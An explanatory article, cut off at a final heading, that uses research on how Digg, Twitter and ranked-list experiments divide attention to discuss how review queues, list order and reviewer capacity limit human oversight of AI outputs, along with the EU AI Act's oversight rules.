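# Visibility policies and human oversight of AI: how votes, followed sources and review queues decide which outputs people see

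## What is a visibility policy, and what has it to do with reviewing AI?

AI systems produce more text, code and recorded activity than people can read, so some rule determines which part people do read, even if nobody deliberately chose it. For example, a reviewer who works from the top of a list is following whatever order the software used. Hodas and Lerman (2013) used the term "visibility policy" for rules of this kind. Their paper, *Attention and Visibility in an Information-Rich World*, examined how the social media sites Digg and Twitter put items in front of their users. Visibility policies also matter for human oversight of AI, because reviewers can only catch a fault in an output that somebody looks at.

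*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the shortage of reading time as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in some period, L the time a reviewer needs to review one properly, and C the total reviewer time available. Reviewers can review everything properly only while V × L ≤ C. Dividing C by L gives the review budget, which is the number of outputs they can review properly in that period.

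In a hypothetical office, an AI system drafts 1,000 letters a day. Checking each letter takes six minutes, so checking them all would take 100 hours. Five reviewers who each read for six hours a day have 30 hours between them, which gives them a review budget of 300 letters. The other 700 go out unread. The reviewers could instead skim all 1,000 at under two minutes each, but then no letter would get a proper check. If 2% of the letters are faulty, the 300 are chosen at random, and the reviewers have a catch rate of 80% (they identify 80% of the faulty letters they see), they will see about 6 of the 20 faulty letters and catch about 5.

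If the volume doubles, there are 40 faulty letters, but the 300 letters the reviewers see still contain about 6 of them, and the reviewers still catch about 5. The office's error log looks the same, while the number of faulty letters going out has risen from 15 to 35. Naito argues more generally that an institution responds to the errors it observes, and it observes only the ones its reviewers detect.

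The shortage is worse in some places than in others. Naito collects figures from fields where anyone may submit work for review. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's total, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Across more than two million preprints, researchers who started using language models raised their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on field and background. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had passed peer review with at least two references that an AI system had probably made up. These figures all concern work that people submit with AI's help, which is quite different from a company monitoring its own system.

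If the reading load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives only 2.6 more years before load exceeds capacity. The growth rate is assumed, and Naito describes the inequality between load and capacity as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated.

### The basic terms, in an inbox

A visibility policy is the rule that determines which items appear, in what order, and for how long. For example, suppose two hundred emails arrive in a program that lists the newest first, on a screen with room for twenty. Only the latest twenty appear at the top of the list, and each stays there until newer messages push it down.

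If an inbox holds two hundred messages, all of them count as exposures, because exposure means that an item has arrived in a person's list or feed, whether or not the person notices it. Visibility is the chance that the person notices the item, given its place in the list and when it appears. The third message has high visibility, while the 150th has very little. People tend to give more attention to items near the top whatever their merit, which is called position bias, so a newsletter in third place may get a glance that an unpaid bill in 150th place never gets. If the owner re-sorts the inbox to put an employer's messages first, the visibility of nearly every message changes, although the exposures stay the same.

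Hodas and Lerman had to define exposure this loosely because their data recorded when a link reached a user's feed and when the user passed it on, but not whether the user looked at it in between. They inferred visibility from how people responded.

### Digg and Twitter in 2009 and 2010

Digg was a news site that relied on its users' votes in place of editors. Users submitted links to stories, and other users voted for the ones they liked. New submissions went into a list called Upcoming, newest first. Once a story had enough votes, the site promoted it to the front page. Digg kept the formula secret to stop people from gaming it, but it appeared to depend on the number of votes and how fast they came in. In *Social Networks and Social Information Filtering on Digg*, Lerman followed 2,858 stories submitted over about a day in May 2006, and 98 of them reached the front page. Lerman reports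 in *Social Browsing & Information Filtering in Social Media* that the vast majority of daily visitors read only the front page, so most visitors did not see the other stories.

Votes decided which stories reached Digg's front page, but by default the stories were then listed by time of promotion, latest first and fifteen to a page. A story with thousands of votes could therefore sit below one that had barely qualified. Visitors could choose to sort by popularity instead. Digg's front page still counts as a vote-based front page, which is any shared page where the votes of many users decide which items appear or how they are ranked.

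Digg also had a friends' feed. A user could list other users as friends and see the stories they had recently submitted or voted for. These friendships were one-way, like following an account today. This was a source-based feed, meaning a personal list of items from the people, accounts or systems that the viewer has chosen to watch. The two kinds of list affected each other, because each vote moved a story towards the front page and also showed it to the voter's followers, who might vote for it too.

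Twitter's feed was simpler in the autumn of 2010, showing each user the posts of the accounts they followed, newest first. It differed from Digg's friends' feed when a second friend recommended the same thing. Each retweet put the link back at the top of the follower's feed, so a link that five friends passed on could appear five times. On Digg, the first friend's vote fixed the story's position, and later votes only raised the number on a badge beside it, so the story appeared once. That badge is a social signal, which is displayed information about what others did with an item.

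These details limit what the research on the two sites can show. Hodas and Lerman used Digg data from June 2009 but analysed only the votes that stories received before promotion. They reasoned that users at that stage mostly found stories through friends, because Upcoming received tens of thousands of submissions a day, too many for users to be likely to discover a story there. Their comparison of Digg with Twitter is therefore largely between two source-based feeds that treat repetition differently, not between voting and following.

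X (formerly Twitter) now opens by default on the "For you" feed, which mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from strangers. The feed ranks posts by a model's predictions of how the user will react to each one, according to the notes to X's published code (X, 2026). Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, points out in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that users who want only followed accounts have to switch to the "Following" feed by hand. X's help pages add, however, that the app then reopens on whichever of the two feeds the user last had open.

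### Where people inspect AI outputs

AI outputs include answers, posts, code changes, proposed commands and records of what a system did. A reviewer is a person who inspects these outputs to judge, correct, approve or reject them. Review happens at five main points, and at most of them someone or something other than the reviewer chooses which outputs the reviewer sees.

- People rate answers for training. In training on human ratings, people score or compare a model's answers, and the developer then adjusts the model so that it gives more answers of the kind they preferred. The developer usually selects the questions and the answers that raters see.
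- People test a system before release, trying to draw out mistakes or dangerous behaviour. They write some of the prompts themselves. Automated tests can add thousands of transcripts, of which people may read only a few.
- People check deployed systems. They may read a sample of real conversations, complaints from users, or items from a risk-ranked queue, which is a list ordered by an estimate of how likely and how serious a problem is.
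- People approve an agent's actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of steps of its own, such as running commands or sending messages. Its permission settings determine which steps wait for a person's consent.
- People review finished work: a programmer reads a code change before it goes into the product, or a lawyer reads a draft before filing it.

A visibility policy does not work the same way at all five. Someone with forty code changes waiting has a list to scan, and its order may well matter. Someone supervising an agent often gets one request at a time, and each holds up the work until they answer it, so position in a list hardly matters. The number of requests the settings let through could matter instead, as could whether the dangerous one is the third of the day or the three-hundredth.

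### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the current text of Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

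Article 14 has no general rule on which outputs overseers must see, how many, or in what order. It requires only that oversight measures be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But this rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are obvious places to use such a system.

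Everywhere else, the companies and public bodies involved make the choice. The European Commission's *Article 26* page, in the version of May 2026, obliges deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves them free to organise their own resources. A hospital or bank could meet that duty with excellent staff and still give them a queue in which they are unlikely to reach the worst cases. A legal paper, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The length and order of a review queue seem to be part of that context.

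None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them when it came into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to AI for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's research note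 *AI Act* (2025). A later standard could be more specific about what overseers have to look at.

### Two views of the reviewer

Hodas and Lerman attribute the patterns they found to human cognitive limits, which on one view would affect reviewers as they do any other reader. They write that a user could in principle keep browsing until nothing was left, but that users rarely do, because they run out of energy, lose interest or turn to other tasks. Only the first of these reasons sounds like a fixed fact about people. Part of the support they cite for it comes from studies of self-control as a resource that runs down with use, an effect that later large replications largely failed to find. The patterns in the data do not depend on that explanation, but the data come from people reading news and posts by choice, so applying them to reviewers at work is an inference.

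The other view is that a directed reviewer differs from a Digg user, who didn't have to vote and could leave the page at any time. An employer pays a reviewer, trains her, tells her what to look for and may require her to clear the whole queue. If she does, the order of the list affects when she reads an item but not whether she reads it. Naito allows for something like this when a fixed medical staff checks AI-assisted diagnoses. The hospital controls the caseload, and better training and tools may help the staff keep up with it.

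The second view is much weaker when a reviewer has more items than she has time to open, because she will miss some however conscientious she is. It is harder to decide between the two views when she has time to open them all. She will still read the fortieth item less well than the fourth if the first view is right, whereas the second view implies that her training and instructions will make up most of the difference.

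## How did Digg and Twitter divide their users' attention?

A Twitter user who didn't pass on a link may have read it and found it dull, or may never have seen it. A visibility policy can explain only the second case, so Hodas and Lerman had to tell the two apart, but they had no record of what people looked at.

### Missed or rejected?

*How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion* (2012) studied Twitter alone. Hodas and Lerman collected tweets with links over three weeks in autumn 2010, from a stream that carried 20% to 30% of the site's activity, and then searched for every other tweet with the same links. They discarded links that spread the way spam does, which left 2,072 links and about 487,000 users who had tweeted them. For their 2013 paper, they added about 3,500 Digg stories from June 2009, with votes from some 140,000 people. They also collected lists of who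 followed whom, to work out when each link reached each person's feed.

A link that arrives five times gives a user five chances to notice it, so on Twitter the researchers focused on links that had reached a user exactly once and calculated what share of those users passed the link on. Such cases were too rare on Digg, so there they used all the arrivals. A low share could still mean that users missed the link or that they rejected it, so the researchers looked for patterns that would fit only one of these explanations.

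Users who followed many accounts were less likely to retweet a link than users who followed few, even when the same number of friends had sent it. Hodas and Lerman then divided the number of tweets carrying the link by the number of accounts the user followed. On that measure, light, moderate and heavy followers responded in much the same way, with heavy followers if anything slightly more likely to retweet. This suggests that heavy followers retweeted less because each link was harder to find in a fuller feed, rather than because they were harder to interest.

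The speed of the responses suggests the same thing. Among people who retweeted a link, those who followed more accounts did so sooner, and the median delay was roughly inversely proportional to the number of accounts they followed. Boredom wouldn't make people respond faster, but a fast-moving feed could, because a user who doesn't see a link early is unlikely to find it at all.

Two users might also have found the same link separately, for example on a news site. To check, Hodas and Lerman looked at people who tweeted a link that nobody they followed had sent them. Those tweets came at a fairly steady rate for about an hour, whereas retweets peaked about two minutes after the link arrived, roughly the time it takes to open a page and read it. So most of the retweets seem to be responses to the feed.

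All this evidence concerns averages over large groups, so it can't show whether a particular user saw a particular link.

### Following more accounts

Using a sample of tweets from 2009, Hodas, Kooti and Lerman (2013) found in *Friendship Paradox Redux* that, among users who followed up to 2,000 accounts, the number of tweets received grew roughly as the 1.14 power of the number of accounts they followed. Someone who followed twice as many accounts therefore received about 2.2 times as many tweets, and someone who followed ten times as many received about 14 times as many.

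They explain this by the fact that most people follow accounts busier than their own. Over two months, 88% of users tweeted less than their average friend. But that alone doesn't explain why the volume of tweets people receive grows faster than the number of friends they follow. If every new friend were equally busy, the two would grow in proportion, however busy those friends were. So people who follow many accounts must also tend to follow busier ones.

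In an example with invented numbers, a reader can get through 50 items a day. She follows ten sources that send her 40, so she reads everything. If she follows 100 sources instead, an exponent of 1.14 means she receives about 550 items a day and can read about 9% of them. If volume grew in proportion to the number of sources, she would receive 400 and could read 12.5%. The exponent makes some difference, but most of the loss occurs because her reading time stays the same. The same arithmetic would apply to a person watching several AI agents in a fixed amount of time, although these studies covered only people reading posts.

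Real users do adjust somewhat. Hodas and Lerman fitted a formula to the share of users who retweeted a link that had reached them once, where n is the number of accounts they followed:

share = 0.22 × n^0.21 / (n + 0.53)

This gives about 3.4% for someone following ten accounts and about 0.6% for someone following a hundred, so following ten times as many accounts cuts the response to any one link to about a sixth. It would be closer to a tenth without the term n^0.21, which is included because people who follow more accounts also use Twitter more. Hodas and Lerman found a similar decline on Digg after adjusting for differences in activity.

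*Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf, 2014) found a less steady decline, using the public tweets of 5.7 million active users from July to September 2009. The chance that a user would retweet any given tweet stayed roughly constant until the user was receiving about 30 tweets an hour. Above that rate, the chance fell as the rate to the power −0.65, so ten times the volume cut it to a little under a quarter of its earlier value. The study also found that incoming volume grew linearly with the number of accounts followed, which conflicts with the exponent of 1.14.

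The threshold of 30 tweets an hour equals 720 a day. Only 10% of the users in that study received more than 500 a day, so fewer than one in ten can have been above the threshold. For everyone else, according to that study, a fuller feed made little difference to the response to each tweet. Hodas and Lerman's formula, however, declines from the very smallest numbers of friends. One paper looked at all tweets by volume received, while the other looked at a selected set of links by number of accounts followed. That difference may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all.

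Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues found that as overloaded Twitter users followed more accounts, the set of accounts whose tweets they passed on hardly grew. The reader in the illustration might therefore give most of her 50 items' worth of attention to a few favourites and almost none to the other sources, rather than dividing it evenly.

Overload also seems to affect which items people pick up. Hodas and colleagues grouped users by how often they tweeted, and within each group compared the third who received the most tweets with the third who received the fewest. The overloaded users were worse at picking up links that few people shared. A widely shared link appears repeatedly, so even someone who reads a small part of her feed will probably see it, but she can easily miss a link that appears only once.

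### Waiting in the feed

On Twitter, after the peak at two minutes, the response rate fell roughly as the delay to the power −1.15. Users passed on a link at about a fourteenth of the rate 100 minutes after it arrived as they did at 10 minutes. The decline was almost equally steep for people who followed few accounts and those who followed hundreds. Digg's curve had a similar shape but stopped at 24 hours, because by then Digg had either promoted a story or removed it from the Upcoming list.

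Hodas and Lerman use the delay as a rough guide to a link's position in the feed, since newer posts push it down. But the delay also depends on how often people open Twitter. Some people who responded after six hours had presumably been asleep, and the link may have been far down their feeds when they woke. To measure the effect of position alone, researchers have to show people the same items in different orders.

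Some earlier researchers had offered another explanation, that responses fall off because news goes stale. If so, a link's age should matter wherever it sits in the feed. Hodas and Lerman tested this by measuring age from the link's first appearance on Twitter, not from its arrival in a particular user's feed, so a link could be a week old when it first reached someone. They found that the chance of a retweet hardly changed with age for links up to ten days old.

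The test has a weakness, though, because links that people still post after ten days may be the ones that stay interesting unusually long. People stop posting a football score, for example, long before then. An average over all links could also hide a few kinds that go stale quickly. Hodas and Lerman saw no sign of staleness on Digg either, but a day is too short to rule it out.

They mention a case in which visibility mattered far more than age. In 2008 an error at Google News put a 2002 story about United Airlines' bankruptcy filing at the top of the page, and the airline's share price plunged. The case shows how much attention a prominent position can bring to an item that nobody would otherwise have looked for. It doesn't show that people are indifferent to age, because many readers presumably thought the story was new.

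### When several friends share the same item

Hodas and Lerman (2013), in *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, wrote a formula for each site to capture the effect of a repeated recommendation, which put a link back on top on Twitter but only changed a badge on Digg. In simplified notation, the chance that a user responds at a given moment is:

Twitter: F(k) × [c × (1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₖ)) + m]

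Digg: F(k) × [c × q₁ + m]

The Twitter formula in the preprint is missing a bracket, so it is unclear what to multiply. In the supplement's derivation, each factor in the product is one minus the visibility of one copy. The version above follows that derivation and places c and m as in the Digg formula. The terms are as follows.

- k is the number of times the link has reached the user. On Digg it is the number of friends who have voted for the story.
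- q₁ is the visibility of the first arrival, q₂ of the second, and so on. Hodas and Lerman estimate each one by multiplying the share of similar users who respond to a single arrival by the rate at which such responses come in after the same delay.
- The product (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₖ) is the chance of missing every copy. Subtracting it from one gives the chance of finding at least one of them.
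- F(k) is the extra response that comes from knowing that k friends have recommended the item. It equals 1 when there has been only one recommendation.
- m is a small minimum visibility, since people can also find a link by other routes, such as another website.
- c is a scale factor, because people on one site may act more readily than people on another.

Hodas and Lerman estimated these quantities separately for each site. The important difference is that Twitter's formula includes every arrival and Digg's includes only the first.

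Suppose a link has reached a user three times, and the copies have visibilities of 1%, 2% and 10%, from oldest to newest. (Real values are below 0.1% because they cover a very short time.) For simplicity, let c be 1 and m be 0. On Twitter, the chance of missing all three copies is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 87%, so the user has a nearly 13% chance of finding at least one. On Digg, the story has stayed where the first vote put it, so its visibility is 1%. To make up for the lower position, the badge would have to make the user about 13 times as likely to respond.

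*The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* (Hodas and Lerman, 2014), the journal version of the paper, tests the formulas on data that wasn't used to estimate them. Its forecasts of how likely users were to respond within the next 30 seconds had an average error of 0.5% on Twitter and 1.5% on Digg. Without F(k), the errors were 0.7% and 12.2%. These figures compare forecast and actual rates across many similar cases, so they don't mean that the formulas could predict which user would vote for which story.

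The social signal therefore seems to have mattered much more on Digg, which displayed it, than on Twitter, which did not. But F(k) may include more than the social signal. Hodas and Lerman point out that Digg users could sort stories by popularity, which would have made a story with many votes easier to find as well as more persuasive. Stories with five friends' votes were probably also better, on average, than stories with one, and the formula averages over differences in content. Even with these effects included in F(k), Hodas and Lerman conclude that Digg's badge did not make up for the visibility that stories lost as they sank.

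These formulas also help explain an older finding. On Digg, the chance that a user responded to something rose at first with the number of friends who had shared it, then fell. Lerman (2016), in *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits*, argues that the fall comes from mixing different kinds of user, not from repetition putting people off. Nearly everyone who receives a link from twenty friends follows a great many accounts, and people who follow that many respond less to everything. When Twitter users are grouped by how many accounts they follow, the chance of a response keeps rising within each group and falls only in the average across groups.

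Lerman's explanation doesn't settle how repetition works. *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* reports an experiment with Twitter bots that compared a model in which every exposure counts separately with one in which the number of different sources matters. The results favoured the second. If that is right, three posts from three friends have more effect than three posts from one friend, and the Twitter formula is too simple.

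### How promotion took a story to everyone

The Digg results so far cover only votes cast before promotion, so they come from the friends' feed. *Social Dynamics of Digg* (Hogg and Lerman, 2012) gives the best account of the front page. It models how stories from June 2009 gathered votes before and after promotion.

Hogg and Lerman divide users into the submitter's followers, the followers of other people who have voted, and everyone else. For each group,

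votes per hour = visits per person per hour × visibility × appeal × number of people who have not yet seen the story

Appeal is the share of people who would vote for an item if its position gave it no advantage. The model represents appeal as the chance that a person who sees the story votes for it, with a separate value for each group.

A new story on Digg was visible first to the submitter's followers. Each vote also showed it to the voter's followers, but that added only about four new people on average. Everyone else could look for it on the Upcoming list, where newer submissions pushed it off the first page in about a minute. Lerman and Hogg (2010), in *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News*, found that Digg's secret promotion rule was close to a simple threshold, under which a story moved to the front page if it passed a certain number of votes within a day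 and otherwise disappeared.

A promoted story spent about three hours on the first page of the list. People who followed none of its voters could find it there or on a separate list of the day's most popular stories, or reach it another way, such as through a link from another site. Hogg and Lerman had no record of which pages people opened, so they used a standard curve for how soon visitors leave a website and fitted it to the votes. By their estimate, about 30% of visitors would reach the second page of a list and about 10% the third.

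The table gives their estimates of the chance that a person would find a story on a single visit, and the story's appeal to each group. The appeal figures are medians for stories that Digg eventually promoted.

| Group | Visibility before promotion | Visibility just after promotion | Median appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter's followers | 57% | 100% (assumed) | 3% |
| Followers of other voters | 10% | 100% (assumed) | 10% |
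| Everyone else | about 0.5% | about 100% | 0.2% |

Promotion to the front page raised a story's visibility most among users with no connection to it. Hogg and Lerman estimate that Digg had about 248,000 active users, each visiting about four times a day. At the median appeal of 0.2%, their equation gives about one vote every two and a half hours from unconnected users before promotion, and about 70 an hour at the top of the front page. The story's appeal stays the same, so the increase comes from its visibility to these users, which rises about 180-fold.

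Hogg and Lerman model followers more crudely, assuming that they always notice a front-page story their friends have recommended. This fits poorly with the evidence on crowded feeds, and Hogg and Lerman accept that it is more realistic for people with few friends than for people with many. If followers missed some of these stories, the stories appealed to them more than the table suggests.

A comparison with Twitter supports the idea that promotion itself made the difference. Lerman, Ghosh and Surachawala (2012), in *Social Contagion*, found that retweets of a link built up smoothly and then levelled off, while votes on a Digg story built up slowly, jumped when the story was promoted, and then levelled off. In July 2010 they also collected more than 20,000 stories that users had submitted to Digg in one day, about 100 of which reached the front page. Votes on the Upcoming list were distributed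 much like retweets on Twitter, with most items getting very few, a handful getting a great many, and no typical total. Promoted stories, however, typically got several hundred votes.

Digg promoted stories that were already attracting votes, so these were probably more appealing to begin with. That could explain why they ended up with more votes than the rest, but not easily why each story's votes sped up so abruptly when Digg promoted it.

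Even stories on Digg's front page drew votes from only a small share of users. According to Lerman, the most popular story of the period, on Michael Jackson's death, drew votes from about 5% of active users, and the next most popular drew fewer than 2%.

### Whose votes got a story promoted

The votes that carried a story to Digg's front page came mostly from a close-knit group of people who followed the submitter or an earlier voter. *Information Contagion* (Lerman and Ghosh, 2010) found that two random users were about 15 times as likely to follow each other on Digg as on Twitter. Lerman and colleagues also found that for many Digg stories, the average voter followed at least ten earlier voters. On Twitter, a person who retweeted a link typically followed just one earlier sharer.

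A small number of very active users submitted a disproportionate share of the promoted stories, and many of them followed one another, so their stories had a ready audience. A story from an unknown user depended on a well-connected person picking it up, and few well-connected people followed unknown users. Who followed whom therefore affected which stories reached the front page.

This matters more because followers often liked different stories from everyone else. Hogg and Lerman found that a story's appeal to the submitter's followers was only weakly related to its appeal to unconnected users, with a rank correlation of 0.22 (1 would mean that both groups ranked the stories in the same order).

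Hogg and Lerman also used early votes to predict how many votes each story would receive in its first 24 hours on the front page. With only the votes cast before promotion, their predicted ranking of stories by votes from unconnected users correlated with the actual ranking at 0.51. Adding the first two hours of front-page votes raised the correlation to 0.85. The votes cast before promotion were a fair guide to what the wider public would like, and the front-page votes made the prediction much better. But Digg put a story on the front page only if it had already won enough early votes.

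## Does the order of a list change what a group concludes?

Digg's records show how each story did where it appeared on the page, but not how it would have done elsewhere. In *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2014) tested the effect of position by showing the same stories to different groups of people in different orders.

### One hundred stories in five orders

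The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each saw a page of 100 science stories from the *New York Times* and university press releases, with a title, a short description and a link to the full text for each story. Their task was to recommend the articles they thought reported important scientific topics. The page showed no vote counts and gave no reason for the order, so participants had no social signal to follow.

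Of the 4,007 people who accepted the task, 2,643 finished it. Lerman and Hogg then excluded everyone who had recommended more than 20 stories, because they typically spent under 10 seconds on each recommendation, compared with 25 seconds for the rest. That left 1,518 participants, who cast 13,932 votes, or about nine each. Participants earned $0.12 each, so they were slightly more like reviewers than Digg's users were, although nobody could mark their choices wrong.

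Each participant saw the list under one of five visibility policies:

- Random: a new random order for each person.
- Fixed: the same order for everybody, as on Digg's front page.
- Reversed: the fixed order upside down.
- Popularity: the stories with the most votes first.
- Latest vote: the story that somebody had voted for most recently first, much as a retweet put a link back on top on Twitter.

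Lerman and Hogg used the random order to measure each story's appeal. Every story spent some time at the top, in the middle and at the bottom, so differences in votes came mostly from the stories themselves. They defined a story's appeal as the share of random-order participants who voted for it. The average was about 9%, and the most appealing stories scored about four times as high as the least appealing. The measure is a little rough because the random group had only 199 people. An average story got about 19 votes, and chance alone could easily move that by four either way, so the votes under any other order could not have matched the measured appeal perfectly.

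The popularity and latest-vote orders depend on what earlier participants did, so a chance event near the start could affect everything that followed. To test this, Lerman and Hogg ran both orderings twice, starting each run with new participants, no votes and the same initial order. They called these repeats "parallel worlds". If the two worlds produce different winners, the ranking depends partly on luck.

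### What each order did to the votes

In the random group, a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down, judging by the votes. Votes rose slightly at the end of the list. Some people may have started from the bottom or wanted to look as if they had read everything.

The table shows the correlation between votes and appeal under each order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last column compares the two parallel worlds, using only the quarter of stories with the most appeal.

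| Order | Participants | Correlation of votes with appeal | Correlation between parallel worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 199 | used to measure appeal | – |
| Fixed | 217 | 0.36 | – |
| Reversed | 221 | 0.35 | – |
| Popularity | 174 and 228 | 0.53 and 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Latest vote | 286 and 193 | 0.69 and 0.70 | 0.81 |

Sorting by popularity worked better than a fixed list, but the order nearly stopped changing after about 50 participants. By then the stories near the top were collecting votes faster than those below them, and the list behaved much like a fixed one.

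Under the latest-vote order, any vote moved a story to the top, however many votes it already had, and votes for other stories soon pushed it down again. People cast about nine votes each, so the next person's list would have opened with roughly the nine stories that the last person had picked. An early lead therefore couldn't keep a story at the top, and votes ended up only slightly more unequal than differences in the stories' appeal alone would produce.

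The parallel worlds differed even more clearly. The correlation between the two popularity worlds was 0.34, which is weak enough to be due to chance. Someone who saw only one of those worlds would have had a definite ranking of the best stories and no sign that a similar group would rank them differently. However, Lerman and Hogg compared only two worlds for each order, and the difference appeared only among the appealing stories, since the others got few votes in every world.

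### Why a better item can stay below a worse one

In a follow-up paper, *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2015) express the chance that a person votes for a story as visibility multiplied by appeal, as in their model of Digg. They set visibility at the top position to 1 and estimate the rest from the random-order data. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a position is equally visible whichever story occupies it, but it is enough to show how a ranking by votes can go wrong.

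Suppose 100 people visit a page that ranks items by votes. All of them see item A at the top, and 20% of them vote for it, so it gets 20 votes. Only 20 visitors get far enough down to see item B, and 40% of them vote for it, so it gets 8. A stays on top. After another 100 visitors, A has 40 votes and B has 16, so the gap has doubled even though people who see both items are twice as likely to vote for B. B can catch up only if more than half as many people see it as see A.

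In the experiment, a poor position was harder to overcome than in this example. The top position raised a story's expected votes by a factor of about five, while appeal varied by a factor of about four, so the most appealing story in a poor position would get fewer votes on average than the least appealing story at the top. But a story can still reach the top gradually if enough people visit, because it competes first with neighbours that are about as visible as it is and can pass them one at a time.

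If the site records how many people saw each item, it can divide votes by views. That gives 20/100 for A and 8/20 for B, which puts B first. But sites often record only that an item was on the page, so they have to estimate views from position. B's score is also based on only 20 people, so a few votes either way would change it a lot.

### Did position or imitation make the hits?

In the best-known experiment on this subject, published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts attributed their results to social influence rather than list order. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, they built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and attracted 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers. Visitors chose songs to listen to, rated them, and could download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs.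 The others were split into eight separate groups and also saw how many earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random arrangement for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and the eight worlds with download counts listed the most downloaded songs first. Both times, downloads were more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with counts, and the effect was larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The researchers attributed these effects to social influence, and treated the sorted column as a stronger form of it.

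But the sorted column both made the counts easier to take in and put the leading songs where people look first. None of the groups saw songs sorted by downloads with the counts hidden. Lerman and Hogg tested that condition with stories instead of songs, and ordering them by popularity produced unequal and unrepeatable results even though no counts were displayed. They concluded that position alone could produce the kind of effects that had been attributed to social influence in the music experiment.

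The music data partly support this reply. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed them and called position the "missing link" in earlier accounts. They report inequality in both experiments on a scale from 0, where all songs have equal shares, to near 1, where one song takes almost everything. Inequality rose from 0.25 to 0.35 with counts in a random grid, and from 0.20 to 0.51 with counts in a sorted column. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, recalculated the increases as 0.15 and 0.31. On either set of figures, counts had some effect when position could not favour any song, and a much larger one when the list was sorted.

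Hashemi and colleagues also tested how well the choices of the first 30 people in each world predicted later downloads. In the random grid, early choices had a correlation of only 0.32 with later ones, while a song's appeal, measured in the group without counts, had a correlation of 0.74 with its success. In the sorted column, the correlations were 0.72 for early choices and 0.56 for appeal. Visitors saw download counts in both experiments, so the counts alone don't explain why early choices mattered so much more in the sorted column. The layout also changed, so sorting may not account for all of the difference.

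Early luck mattered somewhat less over time, although sorting by popularity seems to have slowed this correction. In seven of the eight worlds sorted by popularity, downloads matched appeal better in the second half than in the first, and the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66. In the random grid, the correlation rose in all eight worlds, from an average of 0.63 to 0.77.

Hashemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 13 language models, which chose among new songs by title and then read the lyrics. Most of the models showed little position bias. Yet in 12 of the 13, the first 30 copies' recommendations predicted later ones better than the songs' appeal did, even when the order was random and earlier copies could influence later ones only through the counts. More capable models followed the counts less. For a group of models like these, hiding the counts would probably matter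 more than shuffling the list.

### Showing the vote counts

Hogg and Lerman put vote counts back into the science-story experiment to measure the social signal separately. They showed each story's current vote count on its voting button, under both the fixed and latest-vote orders. They then used their formula to calculate how many votes each story would have received from its position and appeal alone.

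Stories with counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes, relative to that expectation, as stories in the bottom quarter. Average appeal differed by a factor of three between the top and bottom quarters of stories, and average visibility differed by a factor of four between the top and bottom quarters of positions. Hogg and Lerman say the social signal had about half the effect of appeal or visibility.

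The counts also changed what people thought of stories they had opened. People who clicked through to a full article recommended it 50% of the time without counts and 66% of the time with them. The increase held when Hogg and Lerman compared the same stories with and without counts, so it was not simply a result of people opening better stories. In the music data, Krumme and colleagues found that counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Hogg and Lerman suggest that the results differ because their participants were recommending stories to others, while the music listeners were choosing for themselves. If so, reviewers may be more like the people who read science stories, because they also judge on behalf of others.

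People who saw counts also spent about 40 seconds, or 20%, less on the task, which implies that people without counts spent only about 200 seconds on 100 stories. Among people who opened any articles, those who saw counts opened an average of 2.5, compared with 4.3 for those who did not. Votes still matched appeal about as well with counts as without them. Under the latest-vote order, the correlation was 0.79 with counts and 0.77 without. Under the fixed order, it was 0.34 with counts and 0.45 without, a difference that could be chance. Hogg and Lerman therefore describe counts as making the group more efficient. However, they did not test counts together with the popularity order, the combination that had the greatest inequality in the music experiment.

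### A natural experiment at Stack Exchange

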